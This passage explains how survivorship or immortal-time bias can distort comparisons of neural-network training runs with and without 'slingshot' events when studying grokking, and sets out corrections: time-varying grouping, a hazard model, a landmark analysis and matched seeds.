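An experimenter who has only ordinary 32-bit runs might compare those that had a slingshot with those that did not. This comparison can be misleading because a run has to last long enough to have a slingshot, so the two groups can differ even if slingshots have no effect.

Suppose that grokking and the first slingshot occur independently, each at a constant average rate of one per 100,000 steps, and that each run stops when it groks or at step 100,000, whichever comes first. Then 46% of the runs with a slingshot would grok, compared with 76% of the runs without one. Slingshots would look harmful because a run with a slingshot must have reached it without grokking, which leaves less time to grok afterwards.

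Unequal training budgets can create the opposite impression, because longer runs have more time for both slingshots and grokking. If half the runs last 50,000 steps and half last 200,000, and training continues after grokking, then with the same rates 72% of the runs with a slingshot would grok, compared with 48% of the others.

The solution is to let each run change groups at its first slingshot. Steps before that point count as time without a slingshot, and later steps count as time with one. The experimenter then compares the number of networks that grok per step in the two groups, counting only steps before grokking. In both examples, the rate would be one per 100,000 steps in each group, which correctly shows no effect.

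Survival analysis offers a version of this method that also allows the chance of grokking to change during training. The rate of grokking at step t, among runs that have not yet grokked, is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\gamma X(t)},$$

where X(t) is 0 before a run's first slingshot and 1 afterwards, and h₀(t) is the rate without a slingshot. If γ is zero, having had a slingshot makes no difference. If γ is 0.7, it roughly doubles the rate.

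A simpler method is to choose a step in advance, such as 50,000, and keep only the runs that have not grokked by then. The experimenter splits these runs by whether they have already had a slingshot, and compares the share of each group that groks later. In the first example, 39% of each group would grok in the remaining 50,000 steps.

These methods correct for differences in time, but not for differences between the networks. A network that memorises quickly may reach softmax collapse early and also be more likely to grok, which would make slingshots look helpful. Training the same seeds with and without slingshots avoids this problem, because both groups start with identical networks.
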